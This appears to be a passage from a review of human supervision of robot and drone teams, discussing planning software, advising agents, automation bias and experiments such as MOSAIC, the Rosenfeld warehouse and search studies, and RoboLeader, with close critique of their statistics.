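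Prompting the supervisor to review the plan at fixed intervals is crude. If Drone 1 fails with eight minutes left to reach the gully, she needs a new plan immediately. If a new plan would only save five seconds of flying, it isn't worth the 15 seconds she needs to check it. A better system would prompt her when the current plan is about to miss a deadline or when the gain from a new plan exceeds a limit she has set.

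### What people add, and when their edits do harm

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues) points out that planning software typically considers only the variables its designers chose and gives them fixed weights. The formula in the drone example includes flying times and deadlines, but it has no term for the ranger's opinion that the walker is unreliable, or for the fact that a farmer has already looked inside the hut. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) therefore calls for people to supply the reasoning and experience a team needs to respond to events nobody planned for.

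Participants in Ramchurn and colleagues' experiment noticed some of these gaps, including that the software didn't account for their priorities among tasks and sent drones over ground they had already searched. Some also prepared for failures that the software didn't plan for, sending two drones to an important area so that one would remain if the other dropped out. This wastes effort if both survive, but could easily be worth it in the gully where the hiker is most likely to be.

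People do harm when they change one part of a plan without seeing how it affects the rest. After Drone 1 fails, suppose the supervisor insists that Drone 2 keep the hut, as in the original plan. The software can still meet the gully deadline, and total flying time rises only from 14 minutes to 15. But Drone 2 reaches the hut after 13 minutes, whereas Drone 3 would have reached it after seven. If the hiker is sheltering there, the drones find them six minutes later because of an edit that looked harmless.

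Reassigning the hut from Drone 3 to Drone 2 is right if only Drone 2 has a thermal camera and the hut's windows are dark. The supervisor should then enter the camera requirement into the planner if she can. Otherwise, the next automatic plan may assign the hut to Drone 3 again, and she will have to repeat the correction.

Time pressure makes poor edits more likely. Chen and colleagues report that airplane pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues and left others unused. A display could help by showing what an edit does before the drones act on it. In this example, it would show one extra minute of flying and a six-minute delay at the hut. In Ramchurn and colleagues' study, users could check when tasks would finish before carrying out a plan, but they still wanted more control over the kinds of plan the software suggested.

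Planning research has focused more on algorithms than on these questions. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of work on underwater and flying vehicles, concludes that most studies ignore the operator's role. This is a serious gap because a 5% shorter plan has little value if the supervisor spends a minute deciding whether to trust it.

### MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry

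Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, describe a system that shares work by goals. The operator places points on a map, each with a type such as "explore here" or "measure this rock", and the robots divide the points among themselves. Robots can also create some points, although the operator has to confirm that a rock is worth measuring. Each robot scores the available points with

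utility = sum of (weight × feature).

The robot gives each point a score, which is higher if the type of task there suits the robot and lower if reaching it takes more distance or battery. The robot skips any point for which another robot has registered a higher score, and claims the highest-scoring point that remains. It also plans a few steps ahead but gives later steps less weight, since conditions may change before it reaches them.

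Suppose exploring a certain point scores 8 for either of two robots, minus 0.1 for every metre of travel. A robot 30 metres away scores 5 and one 20 metres away scores 6, so the nearer robot takes the point. If that robot fails to explore it, the system releases the point and another robot can take it. The operator revises the mission by adding, moving or deleting points, and doesn't have to approve a complete plan.

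Oberacker and colleagues tested MOSAIC in a quarry laid out like a site for lunar prospecting. Four robots took part in the measured 40-minute run, because water damage had disabled a fifth earlier in the test campaign. The researchers report that one operator supervised five robots, and that the team completed 82.3% of its tasks and kept going when one robot failed completely. The trial shows that a team can start one robot short, but not how well the system reallocates work when a robot breaks down during a mission.

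The 82.3% refers to measurements, of which the robots completed 14 out of 17. The operator was also busy for 78.2% of the run:

| Operator's activity | Share of the run |
|---|---|
| Driving robots remotely | 31.4% |
| Active monitoring | 27.3% |
| Troubleshooting | 19.5% |

The lost robot was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so people had to find the targets and create those goals by hand. Oberacker and colleagues link this to the time spent on monitoring. They also report that the robots were autonomous 86% of the time, but this figure counts only remote driving and troubleshooting as human effort, not deciding what the robots should do. Scientists at a second workstation also helped make those decisions by choosing the exact spots to measure.

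The weights in the formula also had side effects. One wheeled robot had slipped on the wet ground, so the team set a high penalty for long journeys. During the run, the robot favoured nearby points. That may have kept it safe, but a supervisor who didn't know about the penalty could have wondered why it ignored everything further away.

Another robot couldn't run its automatic behaviour at first because of a software and network problem. While working on the fault, the operator used the robot as a mobile camera to help guide one that was taking measurements. The operator improved the plan by finding a use for a half-working robot.

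The MOSAIC demonstration took place in difficult conditions that simulations rarely provide. But it had only one measured run and no comparison method, so it can't show whether goals work better than manual assignment or automatic plans. Ramchurn and colleagues' experiment can compare methods, but only with simulated drones in ten-minute runs.

Planning with a language model needs the same kind of comparison. Oberacker and colleagues mention proposals to coordinate robot teams with such a model, which would turn a supervisor's typed instruction, such as "check the ridge before it rains", into tasks. They reject the idea for their own missions because it would need a constant connection to outside computers. A model running at the base station could avoid that problem. A useful experiment would have supervisors manage the same changing mission with a language model and by setting goals on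 a map, and would measure time taken, missed deadlines and misread instructions. It should also include instructions that the model gets wrong, to test whether supervisors notice the mistake before, for example, six drones fly to the wrong ridge.

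## Software that recommends the next action

Planning software finds work for the drones, while an advising agent recommends the supervisor's next action, which she can take or ignore. In the hiker search, the agent might recommend checking the warm shape Drone 2 detected and, once she has done that, freeing Drone 4.

The guided version of Crandall and colleagues' maze game highlighted the robot to help next, but it followed a schedule fixed in advance for each minute, and scores didn't improve. *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that compares the supervisor's possible actions at each moment and recommends the one that should achieve the most. It was tested with 90 people in a simulated warehouse and 44 in a search, each supervising ten robots. Both groups got more done with advice.

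### The advice problem

In the warehouse, robots carry shelves to packing stations. One person unloads the products, packs the orders and deals with problems. If a product falls on the floor, for example, she can clear it away or mark the spot so the robots drive around it.

To recommend an action, the software needs:

- the state of the robots and the job, such as how many orders are open and how many robots are stuck;
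- the actions the supervisor could take, including doing nothing;
- the time each action takes her;
- the reward, which is how fast the team achieves its goal in a given state. In the warehouse, this is the number of orders filled per minute.

An ideal agent would work out the best sequence of actions for the rest of the session, but there are far too many sequences to compare. This agent looks only k actions ahead and assumes that the team then carries on at the same rate until the end. The value of an action a is

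value(a, k) = R × C + the highest value(a′, k − 1).

Here C is the time the action takes, R is the rate at which the team fills orders while she does it, and a′ is any action she could take next. When k reaches 0, the value is the current rate multiplied by the time left. The full formula also weights each possible outcome by its probability.

Suppose the team is filling one order a minute. The supervisor can fix a small problem in 10 seconds, which raises the rate to 1.5, or a bigger one in 30 seconds, which raises it to 2. The rate stays at one until she finishes. The table shows how many orders the team fills in the time left if she fixes only one of the problems.

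| Time left | 10-second action | 30-second action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 50 s | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 60 s | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| 120 s | 2.92 | 3.50 |

The short action is better only if less than 50 seconds remain. The long action starts to help 20 seconds later, then needs another 20 seconds at its higher rate to catch up. With less than 10 seconds left, neither is worth starting.

### Looking further ahead

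A one-step search treats each action as if it were the supervisor's last, so it can put actions in the wrong order. With 120 seconds left in the example, it recommends the long action, even though she has time for both. If the two improvements add up to a rate of 2.5, doing the short action first gives 4.25 orders, compared with 4.17 for doing the long one first. A two-step search compares these sequences and recommends the short action.

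That is a small gain, but the agent in the warehouse made more than 50 recommendations in each 12.5-minute session. Looking ahead should also matter more when one action makes another possible. If an order contains two products, the supervisor can't pack it until she has unloaded both, so the benefit of unloading the first may appear only several steps later.

Looking further ahead is difficult because the number of sequences grows very fast. The warehouse has 520 possible pieces of advice, most of which name a particular product and packing station. That makes about 270,000 sequences of two and 141 million sequences of three. The agent considers far fewer, because it leaves out actions that aren't possible at the time, but Rosenfeld and colleagues could still search only three steps ahead within a second on a 12-core computer.

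### Estimating times and rewards

The agent has no information about the individual people it helps, so it uses the same estimates for everyone. To estimate action times, the researchers had 30 computer science students do the warehouse job and averaged the time each action took. *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration for Efficient Warehouse Operation*, by Rosenfeld, Maksimov and colleagues, reports an average of six seconds per action. The students completed every action the software recommended, so the agent assumes that actions always succeed.

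To estimate the reward, the researchers ran the warehouse for 150 hours without a person, with software doing the unloading and packing. They placed obstacles and closed-off spots at random and fitted a formula to the results:

orders per minute = e^(−B) × α₄ × open orders − α₅ × (inactive robots)².

B is a weighted sum of the obstacles and closed-off spots, with separate weights for those that block a robot's only route. Each additional obstacle therefore cuts the first part of the formula by a fixed percentage. Because the formula squares the number of inactive robots, the fourth robot to stop adds seven times as much to the penalty as the first.

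In the search, people use small wheeled robots to look for green objects. The reward is the expected time until the team finds the next object. This time falls with the logarithm of the number of working robots, so going from five robots to ten saves as much time as going from one to two. It also falls as the robots spread out. The researchers fitted this formula to simulations without breakdowns, but robots often broke down in the later experiments.

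The search agent also discounts future rewards, because the search's end time is uncertain. A reward t seconds away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ = 1 − 1/(expected duration in seconds). If the search is expected to last 40 minutes, a reward 40 minutes away counts for about 37% of its full value.

A shorter 2015 paper with the same title, by Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, multiplies the expected time to the next object by this discount, γ to the power of C, and recommends the action with the lowest result. Taken literally, this favors slow actions over fast ones with the same outcome. The advantage is only about 2.5% for a one-minute action in a 40-minute search, so it probably changed few recommendations. The 2017 formula instead penalizes actions for the time they take.

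### Results in the warehouse

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran three experiments in the warehouse, each with 30 new students. Each student did two sessions, one week apart. In the first two experiments, the team received 26 orders and had nine malfunctions per session, and only the second session counted because people improved a lot with practice. The agent showed each recommendation on the screen and played it through a headset. Participants earned a small payment for each order but nothing for following the agent's advice.

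| Students | Comparison | Orders filled | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | No agent, one-step agent | 22, 24 | – |
| Computer science | One-step, two-step agent | 23.8, 25 | 91.6%, 80.6% |
| Other subjects | Two-step, three-step agent | 18.4, 21.2 | 98.6%, 98.4% |

All three differences in orders filled were statistically significant, though they may look small because people were already close to the maximum. The one-step agent raised orders filled by 9%, which halved the number left unfilled, from four to two. The earlier warehouse paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues describes the gain as "up to 13%", which doesn't match its own averages.

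The comparisons between agents are the most convincing part of the study. The one-step, two-step and three-step agents all gave advice in the same way, so the better results with deeper searches suggest that the calculation itself matters. An improvement over working without an agent is harder to interpret, because it may come simply from hearing one clear instruction at a time.

A third step probably helps less in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. With the original sequence of orders and malfunctions, the two-step and three-step agents gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, so the researchers switched to a new sequence in which the agents agreed less than 85% of the time. That was a sensible way to test whether a third step can help, but it is weaker evidence of how much it would help in a typical warehouse. The third experiment also had no sessions without an agent, so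 it didn't measure how much these students gained from advice overall.

Bad advice can seriously hurt performance if people have a reason to follow it. The 30 students who provided the action times also had an agent that listed tasks in order of arrival, and the researchers paid them for each recommendation they followed. On average, the students filled fewer than eight orders. They were new to the job, unlike the participants whose results counted in the first two experiments, but inexperience alone seems unlikely to explain such a low number.

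### Better advice, less often followed

The computer science students followed less of the two-step agent's advice, even though they filled more orders with it. The researchers suspect this was because some recommendations made no obvious sense. In the earlier example, the two-step agent recommends dealing with the smaller problem first, and a person who can see the bigger problem may not realise there is time for both.

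The third experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because students of other subjects followed almost all the advice, including advice based on three steps. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the agent more because they were less technical, or because the new sequence of orders was harder. The experiment changed both the students and the sequence, so it can't separate the two effects.

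The acceptance rate is also a rough measure. A recommendation counts as accepted if the person does the action while the recommendation is on the screen, even if she was about to do it anyway. A one-step agent will often recommend what an experienced person would have chosen, which could raise its acceptance rate without making it more useful. Designers shouldn't tune an agent to maximize its acceptance rate. It would be more useful to estimate how much the rejected advice would have helped, for example by running the simulation forward from each rejection with and without the recommended action.

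### Results in the search

The search experiments took place in two simulations, one of an office floor and one of a yard from the computer game Counter-Strike, and on the real office floor with ten robots. The robots chose their own routes, but their sensors failed, they got stuck and they lost their wireless connection. The supervisor freed them, sent them home for repair, or steered them for a better view of a possible object.

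Each person searched twice, a week apart, once with the agent and once without. Half started with the agent. The simulated searches lasted 40 minutes and the real ones 15.

| Place | People | Objects found without agent | Objects found with agent | Area covered without agent | Area covered with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 16 | 31.2 of 40 | 37.7 | 462 m² | 529 m² |
| Simulated yard | 16 | 30.1 of 40 | 34.1 | 845 m² | 1,144 m² |
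| Real office | 12 | 7 of 20 | 14.1 | 305 m² | 462 m² |

All these gains were statistically significant, and 40 of the 44 people found more objects with the agent. They followed more than 95% of its advice. The agent looked only one step ahead, because two-step and three-step searches almost always gave the same advice. Rosenfeld points out in *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising Agents* that search actions depend little on each other. The supervisor can usually free one robot without first checking another robot's object.

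Rosenfeld and colleagues think the doubling with real robots happened because people felt more pressure, partly because some were afraid of damaging the robots, and this left the agent more room to help.

Another explanation may be that the real robots gave the person supervising them much more to fix, so fixing things in a poor order lost more time. Without the agent, real robots were idle for 3,244 seconds. A session lasted only 900 seconds, so this must be the total for all ten robots, or 36% of their time, compared with about 8% in the simulated office.

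Even so, the agent cut the real robots' idle time only to 30%, which isn't enough by itself to double the number of objects found. The robots covered about half again as much area, and people found about a third more objects per square metre covered. The agent may have helped by spreading the robots out and by reminding people to check possible objects. An experiment that switched off one type of advice at a time could show which mattered more.

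Only 12 people took part in the real office, so the true gain could be considerably smaller than 100%. The search experiments also didn't compare the agent with a simpler one, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the calculation. People working without the agent had a list of requests in order of arrival. An agent that always recommended freeing stuck robots first and checking objects second might have done nearly as well.

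### Learning from a few operators

Simulating robots that never fail is cheap, but it leaves out the failures and human decisions that shape a real mission. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) instead use records of people supervising six simulated drones as they search a town. Collecting enough records to train a machine-learning model would be expensive, so they create synthetic ones from a few real ones.

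For each real record, the software works out how long that person took over each kind of action and how often she judged possible targets correctly. It then runs the simulator again from her starting settings, with software in her place:

1. If the real person changed the search settings at about this time, the software makes the same change. Ten minutes into the search, it may also try a random change.
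2. Otherwise, it deals with a broken-down drone or an alert about a possible target, usually the one with the highest confidence.
3. The simulator moves forward by the time the real person would have needed. The software judges targets correctly about as often as she did.
4. These steps repeat until the search ends.

Barr and colleagues made about 1,000 synthetic records from what appear to be only eight real ones, then trained a model to predict how well the rest of a search would go from any state. Targets are rarely found, so the model's score can also include factors such as the area still to be scanned, how long alerts wait and whether the drones send more alerts than the person can handle.

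During a search, the agent estimates the state that each possible action would lead to, scores that state and shows the three best actions. It looks only one action ahead, but its score includes an estimate of what people typically do afterwards. Rosenfeld and colleagues' agent instead assumes that nothing changes after the last action it considers.

In a separate check, the researchers made six synthetic records for each of ten people and measured how closely they resembled the real records. For nine of the ten, the person's own real record was the closest or second-closest match. This is reassuring but not surprising, since each synthetic record starts from that person's settings and copies their changes. It doesn't show that the person would have acted as the software did in a new situation.

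The check on the agent's advice was also fairly easy to pass. For five of the eight real records, simulations showed that people would have found more targets by raising the detection thresholds partway through. The agent recommended this in 11% of situations and recommended dealing with an alert in the other 89%. It never made the mistake of recommending lower thresholds, but neither would an agent that always recommended dealing with the next alert.

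### Two thresholds and one list of messages

The drones in this search use two detection thresholds. If the software's confidence that it has found a person exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the supervisor. If its confidence exceeds only the lower one, the drone takes a closer look around the spot and sends a temporary alert, which she can check if she has time. If the closer look doesn't raise the confidence above the higher threshold, the drone moves on.

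Raising the threshold therefore affects how much the drones search as well as how many alerts the supervisor gets. Suppose a drone over woodland stops 12 times an hour for 45 seconds each time, losing nine minutes of search time. If she raises the threshold so that it stops only four times an hour, it loses three minutes. But a hiker half hidden by branches might then score just below the new threshold, and the alert could expire before she looks.

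Supervisors can set both thresholds, along with speed and altitude, for easy, medium and difficult areas. They rarely changed these settings during a search without advice, perhaps because they had to respond to alerts but not to poor settings. An agent can be especially useful here, since nothing else prompts supervisors to adjust the settings.

The layout of the messages also mattered. In an early version, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice appeared in separate tabs. People felt they had to answer the alerts and often missed the advice. The researchers then put both in one list, with alerts in light green and advice in light orange.

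Showing the supervisor three actions instead of one makes a bad recommendation easier to avoid, but she has more to read and must decide among the three. None of these experiments compared one recommendation with three, so it isn't clear which is better for someone with several drones waiting.

### The test with six drones

Barr and colleagues recruited 40 people in two batches. The first batch provided the records for training. Each person in the second batch, which probably had 20 people, did four 20-minute searches, two with the agent and two without. Half started with the agent. Each search had 18 to 20 targets.

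With the agent's advice, people found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the area. People also changed search settings or area types 6.75 times on average, compared with 2.25 times without the agent. Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 followed the agent's advice and people made the other 2.5 on their own, about as many as they made without it.

Since the number of targets found grew no faster than the area scanned, most of the gain may have come from keeping the drones moving. But the agent also ranked the alerts, and the experiment didn't test the two kinds of advice separately. People handled many alerts the agent hadn't recommended, partly because its list took a few seconds to update. A supervisor who works quickly may often have moved on before the new advice arrives.

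The evidence on targets is weaker than it seems, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement. Such a test is defensible if harm is impossible or irrelevant, but an agent can easily do harm by distracting people or giving bad advice. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values. The one for targets would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the one for area scanned would rise from 0.002 to 0.004, which is still strong evidence. So the agent very probably helped the drones cover more ground, and probably helped people find more targets.

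Participants also estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent and 6.8 without it. That result has the same problem, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039. The estimates are also untested, because nobody tried the search with more than six drones. The experiment shows that the agent helps people do more with six drones, but not that it increases fan-out.

### Does advice add to workload?

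Listening to advice, judging it and deciding whether to follow it are extra work, but the supervisor no longer has to decide alone what to do next. The table shows average NASA-TLX scores for each comparison.

| Job | Without agent | With agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 | 55 (one-step), 53 (two-step) |
| Simulated office search | 62 | 55 |
| Simulated yard search | 61 | 57 |
| Real office search | 62 | 55 |
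| Six-drone search | 58.9 | 57.5 |

None of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2015) claim that the agent reduced workload in the search, but two of their three comparisons were significant only at the 10% level, and the third wasn't significant even at that level. The search results all point to lower workload, which makes a modest reduction plausible, but the warehouse scores point to higher workload.

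Barr and colleagues go further and treat the small difference in their experiment as evidence that the agent doesn't add to workload. As with the vibrating vest, the lack of a significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. In the warehouse, for example, workload was five points higher with the one-step agent. If scores had a standard deviation of 15, then with 15 people in each group that difference would not be significant, and the true effect could be anything from a six-point reduction to a 16-point increase.

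To support the claim properly, the researchers could have decided in advance how large an increase would matter, say five points, and tested whether the data ruled it out. The result would depend on how much the change varied between people, as well as on the average. Suppose 20 people's scores fell by 1.4 points on average. If the standard deviation of the change were 12 points, the data would rule out an increase of more than about three points. If it were 20, an increase of six points would still be possible.

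In the six-drone scores, the biggest improvement was in people's ratings of their own performance, which fell from 54.6 to 48.7 (lower is better). Ratings of mental demand fell by only two points. The overall score may therefore have improved mainly because people felt they had done well. The published table also seems to contain a mistake, since the average weights for searches without the agent add up to about 16 instead of 15.

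An agent could also make most of a search easier but be a nuisance in the busiest minute, when three alerts and three recommendations arrive together. A questionnaire at the end would miss this. None of the participants in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments turned the agent off, though they could have, which suggests it wasn't very annoying, at least for the length of a session.

### From students to working supervisors

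Most of the participants were students, and many studied computer science. The six-drone search had a wider age range, 18 to 62, but most of its participants worked in technology or studied computer science, and all had some video game experience. Rosenfeld and colleagues designed their agent for people with little training in robotics, such as firefighters, so novices are a reasonable group to test. Their results are less useful for predicting what would happen with someone who does the job every day.

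Experienced supervisors may gain less because they already choose well, but in the warehouse, even people who had practised without the agent a week earlier did better with it. Results also varied far more among students of other subjects than among computer scientists. The standard deviation for students of other subjects was 5.5 orders with the two-step agent, while for computer scientists it never exceeded 1.3. An average from a group of technical students may therefore not show how widely the benefit varies among other people.

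Simulation also makes the agent's job easier. The simulator can give it the exact position of every drone and identify which ones are stuck, and the researchers can train the agent in the same simulator they use for the test. Barr and colleagues trained theirs on one half of the town and tested it on the other, which is better than reusing the same streets, but both halves had the same kinds of buildings, trees and drones. They cite earlier work in which software that did well on standard test pictures labelled rocks and branches as people in real searches. If that happened often, the agent could rank false alarms above a stuck drone.

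The search with real robots is the best evidence that an agent trained in simulation can help in the real world, though it involved only 12 people on one office floor. A similar test with real drones would be harder and more expensive, but much more informative than another simulated one. It should compare the agent with a simple rule and let people use the agent for several days, so they can learn when it is wrong.

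Barr's group includes three of the researchers behind the earlier agent, so their study is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. It still shows that the basic idea works with different machines and a different way of estimating rewards. The group also mentions an agent that advises people who drive autonomous vehicles remotely.

Another recent system directs the supervisor's attention and leaves the choice of action to her. In the convoy experiment in *Eyes on the Mission*, an eye tracker checked whether the 25 participants, mostly military cadets, had looked at important changes, such as the loss of a drone. The screen showed a warning or a blinking box only if they hadn't looked within three seconds. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, although 88% said they hadn't noticed them. The experimenters called people away twice in each session, so there were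 probably more missed changes for the cues to flag than there would be in uninterrupted work.

An advising agent could stay quiet when the supervisor doesn't need help. If she has already opened Drone 2's picture, a spoken recommendation to check Drone 2 only interrupts her. The agent could wait a few seconds and speak only if she hasn't started on the most valuable action. The wait might slightly delay her response when she has overlooked something urgent, but it would leave her with fewer messages to judge.

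## When supervisors should not follow the advice

Suppose the advising agent recommends moving Drone 3 from the gully to the ridge, where a walker reported seeing the hiker. The agent's flying times and battery levels are correct. But a ranger has just radioed that the person on the ridge was a farmer, and the agent has no access to the radio. The supervisor should reject this recommendation, even if the agent's last 20 were correct.

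### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Each recommendation has four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor follows it | Good decision | Over-reliance |
| Supervisor rejects it | Under-reliance | Error caught |

An acceptance rate includes the whole top row without distinguishing between the columns. The next table compares three imaginary supervisors who each get 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. The example is simplified so that rejecting right advice always leads to a bad decision and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a good one.

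| Supervisor | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Acceptance rate | Good decisions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 82 | 1 |
| Checks carefully | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 96 | 8 |

The supervisor who accepts everything makes good decisions 90% of the time, but the software would have done equally well without her. The other two accept advice at the same rate as each other, although one checks it carefully and the other effectively chooses at random. The high acceptance rates in the warehouse and search experiments are therefore a poor measure of how well people judged the advice.

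A fair assessment of a supervisor measures both how often she follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice. These rates can be combined into d′, the measure of separation used for alerts. d′ is about 2.9 for the careful supervisor and zero for the one who decides at random.

When the software is usually right, it makes few errors, so it is hard to measure how often a supervisor catches them. If she catches eight of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Researchers therefore often make the advice wrong on purpose to collect more errors.

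### When to overrule the software

Drawing on earlier research, Chen and colleagues say a supervisor should intervene only if her own decision is more likely to be correct than the software's. A supervisor who is right 80% of the time shouldn't overrule software that is right 90% of the time just because she would have chosen differently. She needs a specific reason to think this recommendation is wrong.

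Even a good reason to doubt the advice may not justify rejecting it. Suppose the supervisor notices a warning sign, such as a drone whose reported position looks odd, that accompanies 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the sign appears with eight wrong ones and nine right ones. The advice is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so she should usually look further before rejecting it. The ranger's message about the farmer is much stronger evidence because it removes the reason for going to the ridge.

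The rule is hard to apply because people often overestimate their own accuracy. Some also want to stay in control. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, 84% of participants tended to underuse a target detection aid even though they knew it was better than they were.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A supervisor commits an error of commission when she follows a bad recommendation, such as the agent's advice to send Drone 3 to the ridge. She commits an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as Drone 2 circling an empty field.

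Some acceptance without checking is sensible, since checking takes time. If time is all that matters, a check is worthwhile when

p × c × L > t × (1 + k).

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, c is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the drone time a bad action would waste, t is the time the check takes, and k is the number of other drones waiting.

Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong and a 20-second check catches 80% of the errors. If no other drones are waiting, the supervisor should check any recommendation that could waste more than 250 seconds if it is wrong. With three other drones waiting, that limit rises to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A busy supervisor therefore has good reason to check less, but should still check any advice that could get someone killed, however many drones are waiting.

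Advice can also come too fast for a supervisor to check all of it. The warehouse agent made more than 50 recommendations in 12.5 minutes, or about one every 15 seconds, so no one could spend 20 seconds checking each one.

But people also miss errors they could have caught. In research that Chen and colleagues review, people became complacent about automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. Airline pilots who were short of time often failed to notice conflicts in a proposed action before approving it, especially when the automation did more than they expected. In another simulated control task, software that diagnosed faults improved people's work overall, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

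More reliable software can make people less likely to catch its mistakes, because they have less reason to expect any. Even so, fewer mistakes may get through overall. If the advice is 90% right and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors, two bad recommendations in every 100 get past her. If it is 99% right and she catches only 10% of the errors, an average of 0.9 in every 100 get past her. But it is dangerous to rely on her as a safeguard in the second case, because she catches so few of the errors.

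### Choosing a missile

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested wrong advice while designing a control system for Tomahawk missiles that operators could redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile to send.

Sixty-four engineering students did a simplified version of the task on paper. A grid listed the missiles and targets, and showed how much time remained to redirect each suitable missile. Each student made one choice with the grid alone and another with an aid that ranked three missiles using circles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the aid's first choice was wrong because it conflicted with an intelligence report that the software couldn't take into account.

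| Comparison | Decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid or without it | Significantly faster with the aid | No significant difference (p = 0.222) |
| Wrong or right recommendation | No difference | Lower with the wrong recommendation (p = 0.024) |

Wrong advice did not affect how long students took to decide. A student who noticed the conflict would probably have taken longer to resolve it, so the result suggests that many students either missed it or gave it little thought.

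The evidence for automation bias is weaker than it looks from the p-value. Students who got the wrong recommendation also had an extra report to consider, which may have made their problem harder even if they had not used the aid. The researchers also used a statistical test for paired answers, although each student seems to have seen only one kind of recommendation. A better comparison would give the same report to students with and without the aid.

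Cummings and Guerlain responded cautiously in their next prototype, whose software found all the missiles that could reach the target but didn't rank them. This makes sense because checking the fuel and warheads of 128 missiles is tedious and follows fixed rules, while choosing among the suitable ones may depend on information that only the operator has.

Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when its advice was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft instead of telling pilots what to do.

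That standard seems too strict when mistakes are cheap. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time on her own, 95% of the time when she has right advice and 50% of the time when she has wrong advice. The advice improves her average if its reliability exceeds

(80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 67%.

A supervisor might be safer without advice that is right 90% of the time if the errors tend to come in the most dangerous cases. Following the advice would lead to good decisions about 90% of the time, but that average gives every error the same weight.

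### RoboLeader with false alarms and misses

The most relevant experiments used RoboLeader, an agent that coordinates a team of simpler ground robots and suggests new routes to the person in charge. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes describe two of them in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). In the first, RoboLeader was always right. Thirty people looked for armed insurgents and roadside bombs through the robots' cameras, first with four robots and then with eight, or the reverse. Six times in each mission, a robot needed a new route. Half the participants had RoboLeader, and the others planned the new routes themselves.

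| Average result | Four robots, no RoboLeader | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no RoboLeader | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 75.0% | 77.0% | 61.3% | 62.7% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 46.3% | 48.7% | 26.7% | 23.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |

People with RoboLeader finished their missions in 20.7 minutes on average, compared with 23.8 minutes for those without it, not counting time spent changing routes. This suggests that its routes were better. RoboLeader didn't significantly change the number of targets found or the workload. All three results in the table were worse with eight robots than with four, even when the route advice was perfect.

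In the second experiment, 40 people each supervised four robots while also watching gauges and answering a spoken question every 30 seconds. Each group of ten used a different faulty version of RoboLeader. The experimenters told each group which kind of error to expect and roughly how reliable the advice was.

| Version | Events needing a new route | Events with a suggested route | Unnecessary suggestions |
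|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 60% reliable | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| False alarms, 90% reliable | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Misses, 60% reliable | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Misses, 90% reliable | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The two versions labeled "60% reliable" differed greatly. When the errors were false alarms, five of nine suggestions were useful. When the errors were misses, people had to find and fix eight of the ten problems themselves, and that version reaches 60% only if the ten occasions when it correctly made no suggestion also count as correct.

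People changed a larger share of the routes with the false-alarm versions and with the more reliable ones. Anyone who accepted every suggestion from a false-alarm version would have made all the necessary changes, so a high score on this task doesn't prove that people checked the advice carefully.

When RoboLeader missed events, people found fewer insurgents than when it gave false alarms, but they answered more questions about the situation correctly. They probably spent more time checking the map for missed events and less time watching the cameras. They detected targets no better when they had to make two route changes by hand than when they had to make eight. Chen and Barnes infer that constantly checking the map did more harm than the extra changes. The missions with misses also contained twice as many real events, so the comparison with false alarms isn't quite fair.

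Workload was higher with the 60% versions than with the 90% versions. Trust didn't differ significantly between false alarms and misses. Individual differences mattered most when RoboLeader missed eight of ten events. People who did well on spatial tests changed 74% of the routes, compared with 56% for those who did poorly. People who rated themselves good at controlling their attention changed 73%, compared with 60% for the others. With the 90% version, both attention groups changed 76%.

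False alarms may have caused little trouble because they were easy to check. Every real event had an icon on the map, so a suggestion without an icon was unnecessary. In an earlier experiment, people with good attentional control stopped using alerts that were prone to false alarms, but they had to look at two separate monitors. Chen and Barnes suggest that such people kept using RoboLeader because checking took only a glance. A designer who can't make the advice more accurate may still be able to make its errors easier to see.

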